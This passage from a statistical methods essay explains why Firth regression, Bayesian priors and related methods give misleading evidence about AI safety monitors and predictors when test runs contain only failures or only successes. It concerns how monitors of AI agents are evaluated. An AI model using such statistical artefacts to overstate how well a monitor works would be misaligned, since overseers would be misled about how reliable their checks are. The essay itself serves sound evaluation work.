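*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests how often eight language models refer people who mention symptoms of depression or anxiety to professional help. Its 840 prompts cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, where level 0 means no symptom. For each model, a regression predicted referral from severity and symptom. A model might make no referrals at level 0, which would make maximum likelihood estimates infinite, so the study used Firth's method. Referrals at the higher levels made a comparison possible. All eight models were significantly more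 likely to make some kind of referral at level 1 than at level 0, but further increases in severity did not always have a significant effect.

The penalty also pulls predicted probabilities toward 0.5 because, as *Progression to the mean* (2026) describes, Jeffreys' prior applies to the intercept as well as the slopes. Each of Benson and colleagues' regressions has 45 coefficients, so Firth's method adds the equivalent of 22.5 referrals and 22.5 non-referrals. If a model gave a helpline number in 10 of 840 answers, or 1.2%, these additions would raise the rate in the data to 3.7%.

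With separated data, the penalty also determines one end of the confidence interval. SAS's *Firth's Penalized Likelihood Compared with Other Approaches* reports a simulation of 1,000 data sets of 100 cases each, in which one group almost always had the event and the other had it about 27% of the time. The true odds ratio was e¹⁶, or about 9 million. The Firth estimates averaged 232, and the lower confidence limit was never below 10.4, so the method got the direction right every time. But the highest upper limit was 111,317, so none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value. Kosmidis and Firth explain that for given predictor values there are only finitely many possible outcomes, and hence finitely many intervals, so a large enough true effect lies outside all of them.

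### What the odds ratio of 4.8 measures

With half a case added to each cell, Example A becomes:

| | Failures | Non-failures |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| No flag | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The odds ratio is (50.5 × 0.5)/(10.5 × 0.5) = 50.5/10.5 = 4.8, and the slope is its logarithm, 1.57.

Every outcome in Example A is a failure, so there are no data on the odds of a flag among non-failures, and the method sets those odds to 0.5/0.5 = 1. In effect, this amounts to assuming that the predictor flags half of all non-failures. The odds ratio is then above 1 if the predictor flagged more than half of the prompts and below 1 if it flagged fewer than half. If it had flagged 10 prompts and left 50 unflagged, the odds ratio would be 10.5/50.5 = 0.21, and a flag would seem to indicate safety.

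Example B reverses the rule. The predictor flagged 15 runs and left 285 unflagged, so Firth's odds ratio is 285.5/15.5 = 18.4. If no run fails, a monitor that rarely raises a flag gets a high odds ratio, even if it would not flag a real failure.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a weaker penalty solves the problem. With 500 flagged and 100 unflagged failures, the odds ratio is still 4.98. Puhr and colleagues tested a weaker penalty, which for a flag adds 0.1 to each cell instead of 0.5. In Example A, it gives an odds ratio of 50.1/10.1 = 4.96. As the added amount shrinks to zero, the odds ratio approaches 50/10 = 5, not 1. An analyst who varies the penalty would therefore find a stable estimate, which could be falsely reassuring.

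### A p-value that depends on the number of flags

The usual significance test for Firth's method is the penalized likelihood-ratio test. It takes the highest value of ℓ* with the slope free, subtracts the highest value with the slope fixed at zero, and doubles the difference. Heinze, Ploner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression*, the manual for the R package logistf, that both fits must use the larger model's penalty, because removing a predictor also changes the penalty.

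For a flag and all-failure data, leaving out a constant that cancels,

ℓ* = (n₁ + ½) log p₁ + ½ log(1 − p₁) + (n₀ + ½) log p₀ + ½ log(1 − p₀)

In Example A, the maximum is at p₁ = 50.5/51 and p₀ = 10.5/11, where ℓ* = −4.844. With the slope fixed at zero, both probabilities are 61/62 and ℓ* = −5.119. The test statistic is 2 × 0.275 = 0.55, which gives a p-value of 0.46. The matching 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.025 to about 910. If the analyst instead fitted a separate model without the flag and used its own penalty, the statistic would be −1.8, but a likelihood-ratio statistic should never be negative.

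The p-value also depends on how many prompts the predictor flagged, so identical outcomes don't guarantee a large value like 0.46. Suppose 5,000 flagged and 10 unflagged prompts all fail. The odds ratio is 5,000.5/10.5 = 476, the test statistic is 4.76 and the p-value is 0.03. The predictor now appears to have a statistically significant effect, even though every prompt still failed.

When both groups are large, the statistic is close to

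−ln(4s(1 − s))

where s is the share of cases that the predictor flags. This is zero if the predictor flags half of the cases, and it grows as the share moves toward 0 or 1. It passes 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, when the predictor flags more than about 99.5% of cases or fewer than about 0.5%.

By the same arithmetic, a monitor that flags 10 of 5,010 runs, none of which failed, would have an odds ratio of 476 and a p-value of 0.03. This result is plausible when the agent rarely fails and the monitor rarely flags runs, and a developer could easily report it as proof that the monitor predicts failures.

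### Scores and skewness

If the predictor gives a score instead of a flag, the slope depends on how skewed the scores are. To see why, subtract the mean from every score so that Σxᵢ = 0, and suppose all n cases are failures. If the slope is zero, every case has the same probability p, and the equation for the intercept gives p = (n + 1)/(n + 2). The leverage of case i is 1/n + xᵢ²/Σxⱼ². Substituting both into the left side of the equation for the slope gives

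(½ − p) × Σxᵢ³ / Σxᵢ²

This expression is the rate at which the penalized log-likelihood rises as the slope increases from zero. The first factor is negative, since p is close to 1. Σxᵢ³ is positive if the scores are skewed to the right, meaning a few are far above the rest. Then the penalized likelihood rises as the slope becomes negative, so high scores appear to protect against failure. If the scores are skewed to the left, the estimated slope is positive. In data without failures, p is close to 0 and both directions reverse.

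For example, suppose five failures have scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. These scores are skewed to the right, so Firth's slope is negative. Their logarithms are evenly spaced, which gives a slope of zero. Their negative reciprocals, −1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and −1/16, are skewed to the left, which gives a positive slope. All three versions rank the cases identically and would have the same AUROC in any test with both outcomes, so the sign of Firth's slope here depends only on the scale the developer chose for the score.

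### Ridge regression, log-F, FLIC and FLAC

Other penalized methods give different answers for Example A. These answers follow from the methods' equations, so no simulation is needed to find them.

Ridge regression subtracts λβ² from the log-likelihood, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-F(1,1) method multiplies the likelihood by e^(β/2)/(1 + e^β), which is largest at β = 0. Both usually leave the intercept unpenalized. As the intercept grows, the log-likelihood approaches zero for every slope, so only the penalty determines the slope, and it pulls the slope to zero. The fit therefore gives a slope of zero and an infinite intercept. The slope is zero because the penalty is centered there, so it is not evidence that the predictor is useless. Normal and Cauchy priors centered on zero have the same effect if the intercept has no prior.

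Some software penalizes the intercept too. Ridge regression then gives a positive slope in Example A whether 1 means "flag" or "no flag". These two results contradict each other, since they imply opposite effects of the flag. Both slopes are positive because the penalty shrinks the intercept, and a positive slope partly makes up for this by raising the predicted probabilities toward 1.

Puhr and colleagues designed two corrections, FLIC and FLAC, for the bias in Firth's predicted probabilities. They illustrate both with an example of 105 cases, in which the event occurs in 5 of the 100 cases with x = 0 and in 1 of the 5 cases with x = 1.

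| Method | Predicted risk, x = 0 | Predicted risk, x = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

FLIC keeps Firth's slope and changes the intercept until the average prediction equals the observed rate. In Example A the observed rate is 100%, which requires an infinite intercept. Every predicted probability is then 1. The odds ratio of 4.8 remains in the output but no longer affects any prediction.

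FLAC gives the real cases and Firth's invented cases separate intercepts but a common slope. In Example A, the model fits the real cases perfectly with any slope once their intercept is infinite, so only the invented cases determine the slope. Failures and non-failures are equally common among the invented cases at every value of the predictor, so the slope goes to zero.

Puhr and colleagues compared these methods in 45 simulated scenarios with ten predictors and more than 20 expected events each. Firth's method overestimated the event rate by up to 19.4% in relative terms. FLIC reduced the typical error of the predicted probabilities by up to 16.2% compared with Firth's method, and FLAC reduced it by up to 23.4%. Ridge regression usually had the smallest error, but its confidence intervals were unreliable. Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer FLAC to FLIC. Separation occurred in at most 4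 of 1,000 data sets per scenario, and they excluded those data sets. Their results are a good guide for data with a few dozen failures among many non-failures, but they don't cover single-class data.

### Exact conditional regression

Exact conditional regression uses no penalty. It holds the total number of failures fixed and measures how unlikely their arrangement among flagged and unflagged cases is. If one of the 60 prompts had not failed, there would be 60 possible arrangements, one for each prompt that could have been the exception. With 60 failures in 60 prompts, only one arrangement is possible, so its conditional probability is 1 for any slope. The p-value is therefore 1, and the confidence interval for the slope runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

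This is the most accurate result of any method considered here, because it implies nothing about the predictor. In the SAS simulation, where both outcomes occurred but one cell was empty, the exact method gave a finite lower limit and an infinite upper limit. For Example A, both limits are infinite.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has the side effect under study. Many meta-analysis methods add 0.5 to empty cells, but *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs* (Cunen and Hjort, 2026) advises against this because it can cause large biases. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* instead adds 1 divided by the size of the opposite group. In Example A, this adds 1/10 to both cells for flagged prompts and 1/50 to both cells for unflagged ones. The odds of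 failure are then 50.1/0.1 = 501 for flagged prompts and 10.02/0.02 = 501 for unflagged ones, so the odds ratio is exactly 1, whereas the 0.5 correction gives 4.8 for the same 60 failures.

Statisticians disagree about whether a trial without events provides any information about the odds ratio when other trials do have events. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, reanalyze 48 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, 25 of which had no cardiovascular deaths in either group. Exact conditional analysis gives those 25 trials no weight. The researchers argue that this wastes information if all the trials share one odds ratio. They developed a method that uses every trial, but it still needs at least one event in each group somewhere in the collection. The method might help a developer combine Example B with tests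 of other agents that sometimes fail, but it can't estimate an odds ratio from Example B alone.

Safety benchmarks often contain such a mixture. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) counted harmful tool calls by 30 models in five languages. When the system prompt told the models to refuse unethical requests, 12 models had the same rate in Hindi as in English, and most such ties were at zero. The evidence that language matters came from the other 18 models, of which 14 did worse in Hindi and 4 did worse in English.

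### How many non-failures are enough

The case for penalization quickly gets stronger as the missing outcome appears in the data. Suppose the predictor still flags 50 of 60 prompts, but some of the 10 unflagged prompts do not lead to harmful output. The exact p-values are two-sided.

| Non-failures, all unflagged | Firth's odds ratio | Penalized test, p | Exact test, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 0.46 | 1 |
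| 1 | 15.9 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 29.7 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The data are still separated in every row, because every flagged prompt is a failure. From the second row on, however, the outcomes support a positive slope, and the penalty only keeps it finite. With three non-failures, Firth's method is a sensible choice, but the size of the odds ratio still depends heavily on the penalty. Adding 0.1 to each cell instead of 0.5 raises it from 47 to 219. The analyst should therefore emphasize the direction and the lower confidence limit, calculated from the penalized likelihood.

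With a single non-failure, the penalty can reverse the direction of the estimated association. If the one harmless prompt is among the 50 that the predictor flagged, the flagged prompts have the lower failure rate, and maximum likelihood gives a slope of minus infinity. Yet Firth's odds ratio is (49.5/1.5)/(10.5/0.5) = 1.6, which suggests that flagged prompts are more likely to fail. Adding 0.1 to each cell instead of 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.44. An estimate that changes direction with the penalty is not usable, and the exact test gives no evidence in either direction.

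Varying the penalty reveals the problem when the data contain one flagged non-failure, but not when they contain none, because the result in Example A is about 5 at any weak penalty. The analyst can detect the second case only by counting both outcomes. If either count is zero in the whole data set, the analyst should not report a slope, an odds ratio or a p-value for the predictor. If a count is zero only in some groups, as it was for the 76ers, Firth's method is appropriate as long as other groups have both outcomes and the model links the groups.

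## Adding outside information through a Bayesian prior

The penalty in Firth's method is a standard prior that ignores what an analyst already knows about a model or predictor. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge, such as results from tests of earlier models. This works well for the failure rate, because 300 clean runs are already substantial evidence and the prior only adds to it. But single-class data provide almost no evidence about the slope, so the estimated slope mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

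### Priors for the failure rate

A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data come in. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the distribution after the data. For a failure rate p, the usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and its mean is a/(a + b). A clean result in n independent cases multiplies this density by (1 − p)ⁿ, so

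Beta(a, b) before the test → Beta(a, b + n) after n clean cases

The parameters a and b therefore act like counts of earlier failures and non-failures. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates as equally likely, and Jeffreys' prior is Beta(½, ½). In Example B, an informative prior could come from earlier versions of the agent. Suppose they failed in 4 of 2,000 comparable runs. Because the new version may behave differently, the analyst counts each old run as a quarter of a new one, which gives 1 failure and 499 non-failures, or Beta(1, 499).

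| Prior | 95% upper bound after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.64% |
| Beta(⅓, ⅓) | 0.49% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.001% |
| Earlier versions, Beta(1, 499) | 0.37% |

Given the prior, the true failure rate has a 95% probability of being below each of these bounds, which can't be said of the exact frequentist bound. The uniform prior gives nearly the same bound as the exact method because using it is equivalent to adding only one clean run.

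An informative prior can also raise the bound. If the earlier versions had failed in 20 of the 2,000 runs, the same discount would give a Beta(5, 495) prior and an upper bound of 1.14%.

All these bounds treat the 300 runs as independent. If only the 30 scenarios count as independent observations, the upper bound is 9.2% with the uniform prior, 6.2% with Jeffreys' prior and 0.56% with Beta(1, 499). The last figure comes mostly from the prior, which already gives an upper bound of 0.60% before any new runs. If the old runs behind that prior were also clustered, the analyst should discount them further.

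### The dispute over priors for zero counts

The table's first four priors are all used in the literature to express little or no prior knowledge, yet their bounds differ by a factor of almost 900. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) concludes that no prior is really noninformative when an event has never occurred. Winkler and colleagues add that the symmetric defaults put half their probability on rates above 50%, which they consider absurd for most rare events. They recommend an informative prior instead. In their example, an older contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. They set the prior mean at 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, which gives Beta(0.042, 27.96). The posterior bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8%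 from the rule of three.

In *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen instead argue against parameters below 1. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) reports their objection that such a parameter gives the prior too much influence on the posterior. The prior has a spike at zero, and a clean result removes everything else. In a 2013 talk listed in CARMA's *Statistics Seminar* at the University of Newcastle in Australia, Tuyl explained that they prefer the uniform prior when the prior is meant to influence the result as little as possible. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same three statisticians show that the uniform prior is one of only two common default priors that agree with the rule of three.

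Their objection applies to Winkler and colleagues' own prior. Beta(0.042, 27.96) has a sensible mean and upper limit, but it implies a 50% probability that the reaction rate is below about one in 700 million. Nothing known about the old agent supports that belief, which is the main reason the bound is so low. An analyst who fits a beta prior to a mean and an upper limit should therefore check the prior's median too.

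Kerman argues that the uniform prior can be misleading too. When a large sample contains a single event, the uniform prior puts 74% of the posterior probability above the observed rate. A Beta(⅓, ⅓) prior splits the posterior almost evenly around the observed rate, so he calls it neutral. But no prior can do this when the count is zero, because the posterior can't extend below the observed rate of 0%.

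For a safety report, the uniform prior is the easiest default to defend because it gives a cautious bound that is also justified under the exact method. In Example B, choosing between the uniform and Jeffreys priors changes the bound by a factor of 1.5, while correlation between runs can change it by a factor of almost ten.

A different kind of prior allows for a failure rate of exactly zero. Jeffreys proposed giving some probability k to a rate of exactly 0, the same to a rate of exactly 1, and spreading the rest evenly. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) derives the resulting probability that an unbroken run of one outcome will continue forever. Its formula for n cases is

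(n + 1)k / ((n + 1)k + 1 − 2k)

With k = ¼, this is 301/303, or 99.3%, for Example B. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be zero, and 37 clean runs would have been enough for that. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes a slightly different way to include such a point mass. A point mass suits questions where "never" is a serious possibility, such as whether a physical law has exceptions. A developer would need a strong argument for assuming a 25% chance that an agent whose actions vary from run to run can never fail.

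### When an upper bound is not cautious

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an input to further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, and that probability depends on the test's false alarm rate. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases.

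The probability that she had the disorder is about 2% if the false alarm rate is set to the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, and 100% if it is set to the observed rate of zero. Based on expert advice, the researchers chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gives a posterior mean false alarm rate of 1/14,000 and a probability of about 5%. Allowing for many false alarms makes the rule-of-three bound look cautious, but it also makes a real illness seem less likely.

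A developer faces the same calculation when a monitor that has never given a false alarm flags a run for the first time. To estimate the probability that the alarm is genuine, the developer should use the posterior mean of the false alarm rate. An upper bound on that rate would understate the probability and make the alarm too easy to dismiss.

### A posterior without data

Bayesian software can also return an answer for an error rate that the test did not measure. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) put beta priors on a classifier's recall and on its true negative rate, which is one minus the false alarm rate. They consider the uniform prior the most suitable objective choice, although they concede that it is equivalent to having already made two observations.

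In Example B, the false alarm rate then has a posterior of Beta(16, 286), with a mean of 5.3%. Recall keeps its uniform prior because no run failed, so its mean is 50%. Putting both means into the AUROC formula gives

½ × (1 + 0.50 − 0.053) = 0.72

The posterior probability that recall exceeds the false alarm rate, and thus that the predictor beats chance, is 94.7%. This figure comes from the prior, which treats all recall values between 0% and 100% as equally likely, and most of those values lie above 5%. A monitor that flagged 15 runs at random would get the same figure, so it is not evidence of skill.

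### The default Cauchy prior for a slope

In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) recommend a prior for logistic regression that rules out little except implausibly large effects. They reason that a change of 5 in the log-odds moves a probability from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%, and that typical changes in a predictor rarely have larger effects. They first subtract the average from each yes-or-no predictor and rescale other predictors to a standard deviation of 0.5. Each slope then gets a Cauchy distribution with center 0 and scale 2.5, which is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails and half of its probability between −2.5 and 2.5. The intercept gets a wider Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10.

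The method works well on separated data that contain both outcomes. In survey data on the 1964 US presidential election, no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the coefficient for race was minus infinity. The Cauchy prior gave a finite estimate and hardly changed the estimates for other elections. White respondents had voted both ways, so the survey itself showed the direction of the effect.

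In Example A, centering gives the flag a value of 1/6 for flagged prompts and −5/6 for unflagged ones. All outcomes are failures, so a steep slope is possible only with a high intercept. For example, suppose the unflagged prompts must have at least a 90% probability of failure. With a slope of 0, the intercept has to be at least 2.2, but with a slope of 10 it has to be at least 10.5. The prior gives these ranges probabilities of 43% and 24%. A slope of 10 therefore becomes less plausible after the test, but by an amount that depends on the prior for the intercept. Numerical integration gives the following results for the slope:

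| | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 50% | −2.5 to 2.5 | −2.5 to 1.8 |
| Middle 95% | −32 to 32 | −20 to 12 |
| Probability of a positive slope | 50% | 47% |

The data barely change the probability that a flag goes with more failures, even though the posterior is narrower than the prior. Whether that probability rises or falls depends on the coding. Without centering, it is 59% if 1 means "flag" and 45% if 1 means "no flag". Firth's method gave an odds ratio of 4.8 for the same 60 prompts, which suggested more strongly that the predictor was useful.

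Gelman and colleagues' software reports the posterior mode, the point where the posterior density is highest, instead of the whole distribution. For single-class data and a centered predictor, the mode of the slope is exactly 0. This is because the prior peaks at 0, and at that slope every case has the same predicted probability, so the effects of cases above and below the predictor's average on the slope estimate cancel. The mode is 0 whatever the flags or scores are, so it is as uninformative as the zero from ridge regression.

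### When the posterior mean does not exist

Many analysts draw random samples from the posterior and report their average. With Cauchy priors and separated data, the posterior may have no mean for that average to approach. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, call a variable a solitary separator if it separates the outcomes without the intercept or any other variable, so that its values are zero or above for every failure and zero or below for every non-failure, or the reverse. They prove that, with independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient's posterior mean exists if and only if its variable is not a solitary separator.

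In single-class data, any variable whose values never change sign is a solitary separator. The intercept always qualifies, because its variable equals 1 in every case. Uncentered flags and uncentered risk scores from 0 to 100 also qualify, because they are never negative. A centered flag takes both signs, so it is not a solitary separator and its coefficient has a posterior mean.

Example A with an uncentered flag shows why. As the slope β grows, the predicted failure probability rises toward 1 for flagged prompts and stays the same for unflagged ones, so the likelihood never falls. The posterior's right tail therefore shrinks only as fast as the Cauchy prior's, in proportion to 1/β². Computing the mean multiplies this by β, which gives terms proportional to 1/β. Their sum is infinite, so the posterior has no finite mean. With a centered flag, a steeper slope also requires a higher intercept,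 which the prior makes less probable. The tail then shrinks like 1/β³, fast enough for a finite mean but too slowly for a finite standard deviation.

Software will print an average and a standard deviation whether or not they exist. In a simulation by Ghosh and colleagues of 30 cases with a solitary separator, the running average of the separator's coefficient was still drifting after a million draws. The median and other percentiles always exist, and so do average predicted probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 1.

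Priors with lighter tails than the Cauchy always give a posterior mean. These include normal priors and Student-t priors with more than one degree of freedom, whose tails are between those of the Cauchy and the normal. Ghosh and colleagues compared the three on a data set of heart scans, where two yes-or-no features separated the outcomes before centering. They fitted the model to 80 patients and tested it on 187 others.

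| Prior | Posterior means for the two features | Test cases misclassified | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 10.0 and 5.6 | 27.3% | 0.172 |
| Student-t, 7 degrees of freedom | 3.2 and 1.7 | 25.7% | 0.165 |
| Normal | 2.7 and 1.4 | 25.1% | 0.163 |

A coefficient of 10 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 22,000, which is hard to believe for one feature of a scan. The normal prior gave an odds ratio of about 15 and slightly better predictions. On a diabetes data set without separation, the choice of prior made almost no difference. Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors for a full Bayesian analysis of separated data, or Student-t priors if large effects are plausible.

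Their advice is sound for safety data that include a few of the missing outcomes. It doesn't help in Example A, where normal priors with the same scales give a 49% probability that the slope is positive. The estimates are more stable, but they contain no more information about the predictor.

### Borrowing strength from other models and tasks

A single-class test set may belong to a larger collection. If other agents have both failed and succeeded under the same predictor, a hierarchical model can use their results to set the prior. For run i of agent g, it takes the form

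log-odds of failure = α_g + β_g xᵢ, with α_g ~ N(μ_α, σ_α²) and β_g ~ N(μ_β, σ_β²)

Each agent has its own intercept and slope, drawn from normal distributions that all agents share. The analyst estimates the means and variances of those distributions jointly with the other parameters. Data from agents with both outcomes provide estimates of the typical slope and how much slopes vary. 300 clean runs from one agent mainly constrain that agent's intercept, which must be low.

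Suppose tests of many other agents show that slopes have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The slope for the agent in Example B then has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.4 and 3.6, which corresponds to an odds ratio between 1.5 and 35. This prediction is useful, but it would be nearly the same if the predictor had flagged 150 of the 300 runs instead of 15. It also assumes that this agent resembles the others. If the agent is much safer because training removed the failures that the predictor recognizes, the remaining failures may be the ones the predictor misses.

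Reliability engineers use the same approach for equipment that has never failed. According to *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014), borrowing data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results than using a noninformative prior.

Several recent AI evaluations use hierarchical models, though for performance rather than for safety predictors. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives each test question or prompt its own success rate, drawn from a shared beta distribution. It also models variation across prompt templates to estimate from few trials how sensitive a system is to wording. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares performance on five laboratory tasks between novices who had a language model and novices who had only the internet. It fits models that treat the tasks separately and models that partially pool them, then chooses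 a pooled model by cross-validation. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates a comparison of two models on three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero even though the models differ. The paper recommends a hierarchical model with prior information on task performance, which reduces the noise from the small task.

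*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a limit of pooling in a joint analysis of nine agent benchmarks. Models and scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) that appear in several benchmarks connect the results. Without that connection, the prior still produces an estimate of the difference, but the data can't identify it. The 76ers' losses were informative because their opponents also played other teams. Ten agents that all have clean records provide an estimate of each agent's intercept, but they can't be used to estimate the slope that relates the predictor to failure.

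Even with mixed groups, the shared slope can blend differences within groups with differences between them, as a pooled AUROC does. Adding each group's average score as a separate variable separates the two. The slope on a run's own score is then estimated from differences within groups, and single-class groups provide almost no evidence about these.

A hierarchical model can also handle the unknown correlation between runs of the same scenario. Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model in which the spread between clusters has a prior instead of a fixed value. For failures in Example B, their priors give an upper bound of about 6%, between the 0.99% for independent runs and the 9.5% for runs that always agree. But the prior median for the correlation is 0.59, and data with no failures can't correct it much.

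### Checking how much the data changed

An analyst who uses a prior should name the data behind it. To address the worry that researchers could rig their priors, Gelman (2017) asks for a "paper trail" of every modeling decision, including conventional ones. He attributes some well-known false findings about beauty and the sex ratio of children to the use of a flat prior, which left out a large literature showing that the ratio hardly varies. For a safety predictor, the trail would list the earlier tests, their counts of failures and non-failures, the discount for differences between models, and the date on which the analyst fixed the prior.

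The next step is to plot the prior and posterior on the same axes. Suppose earlier red-team campaigns suggest a normal prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for the slope in Example A, and the intercept has a normal prior with standard deviation 10. The slope's posterior mean is about 1.95, and the probability that the slope is positive is 98% both before and after the test, so the two curves would almost coincide. A report that gave only the posterior would appear to contain strong evidence for the predictor, but all of that evidence came from the earlier campaigns.

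Analysts can supplement the plot by expressing the prior's influence as an equivalent number of data points, the measure used in *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014). In a logistic regression for lupus, Gelman and colleagues' Cauchy prior was equivalent to about two to six cases, no more than 10% of the information in the data. The paper argues that analysts should show that a prior is weak in each analysis instead of just calling it weak. In Example A, however, the same prior supplies nearly all the information about the slope.

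The analyst should then vary the prior. With the normal prior in the example above, moving its mean from 2 to 0 lowers the probability of a positive slope from 98% to about 50%, so any claim about the predictor depends entirely on that choice. For the failure rate, the analyst can work backward from the claim. Concluding with 95% probability that the agent in Example B fails in less than 0.5% of runs requires a Beta(1, b) prior with b of at least 298. The developer must therefore have prior evidence equivalent to about 300 runs with a failure rate of about one in 300. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) takes a similar approach, in which experts only have to judge whether certain borderline priors are plausible, which is much easier than specifying an entire distribution.

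If the posterior for a slope barely differs from its prior, the analyst should report the slope as an assumption, with its source, rather than as a test finding. If the posterior does differ, the analyst should check why, because the prior on the intercept or the coding of the flag can also shift it, as in Example A. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules*, warn that relying on any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. For the slope, single-class data are an extreme version of this problem, however many cases they contain.

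For the slope, the Bayesian analysis only restates the prior, whichever distribution is chosen. Defenders of the method say that it at least states the prior openly. The textbook chapter *Prior distributions* urges analysts to address the prior directly instead of treating it as an embarrassment, partly because its influence may be unintentional. Firth's odds ratio of 4.8 also rests on a prior, but the output doesn't show this. In the Bayesian analysis, plotting the slope's prior and posterior as two nearly identical curves makes the lack of evidence obvious.

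The reply succeeds only if readers see both curves. An openly stated assumption can still be useful. For example, a developer who has to decide today whether to deploy a monitor can act on how it performed on similar agents. But if a regulator asks whether this test showed that the monitor works, the answer should be no, even if the posterior probability is 98%.

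## Switching to graded, repeated or timed outcomes

A prior brings in information from other tests. The test itself may also hold more information than the labels "failure" and "non-failure" record. Two harmful outputs can differ in how much harm they could do, and two prompts that both made a model fail can differ in how reliably they do so. A graded outcome, which has more than two values, keeps these differences.

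Example A has no pairs of prompts with different outcomes. If each of its 60 outputs had a different harm score, all 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 pairs would have different outcomes, and 500 of them would contain one flagged and one unflagged prompt. A regression could also estimate a slope, because an intercept alone would no longer fit the outcomes perfectly.

However, the new analysis tests a different ability. A predictor that ranks failures by severity may still not distinguish failures from non-failures, and the reverse is also possible.

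### Harm scores from a judge

One judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark gives each output a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Suppose this judge had graded the outputs in Example A as follows:

| | Score 0.75 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 10 | 40 |
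| No flag | 6 | 4 |

All 60 outputs are still failures. But among the 500 pairs of a flagged and an unflagged prompt, the flagged prompt has the higher score in 240 and the lower score in 40, and 220 are ties. Counting ties as half gives a concordance of (240 + 110)/500 = 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.017. The odds ratio for the top score is (40/10)/(4/6) = 6. This odds ratio depends on the outcomes and would be 1 if 8 of the 10 unflagged prompts had received the top score, whereas Firth's odds ratio of 4.8 depended only on the number of flags.

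For a predictor with many values, the simplest summary is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is the ordinary correlation between the predictor's ranks and the harm score's ranks. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on the scale of either score.

Ordinal regression gives a slope. The usual version, the proportional-odds model, fits one logistic regression for every boundary j between two grades:

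log(P(scoreᵢ ≥ j) / P(scoreᵢ < j)) = αⱼ + βxᵢ

Each boundary has its own intercept, but all of them share the slope β. In Example A no output scored below 0.75, so the intercept for the boundary below 0.75 goes to infinity, and the slope comes entirely from the boundary between 0.75 and 1. The model assumes that the same slope applies to the boundary between harmless and harmful output, which can't be tested with data that contain no harmless output.

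If a judge gives scores anywhere between 0 and 1, beta regression is an alternative. It assumes the scores follow a beta distribution whose mean μᵢ satisfies log(μᵢ/(1 − μᵢ)) = α + βxᵢ. The basic model can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, which judges give often, so it needs extra terms for the probability of each endpoint. If there are only five possible scores, ordinal regression is better.

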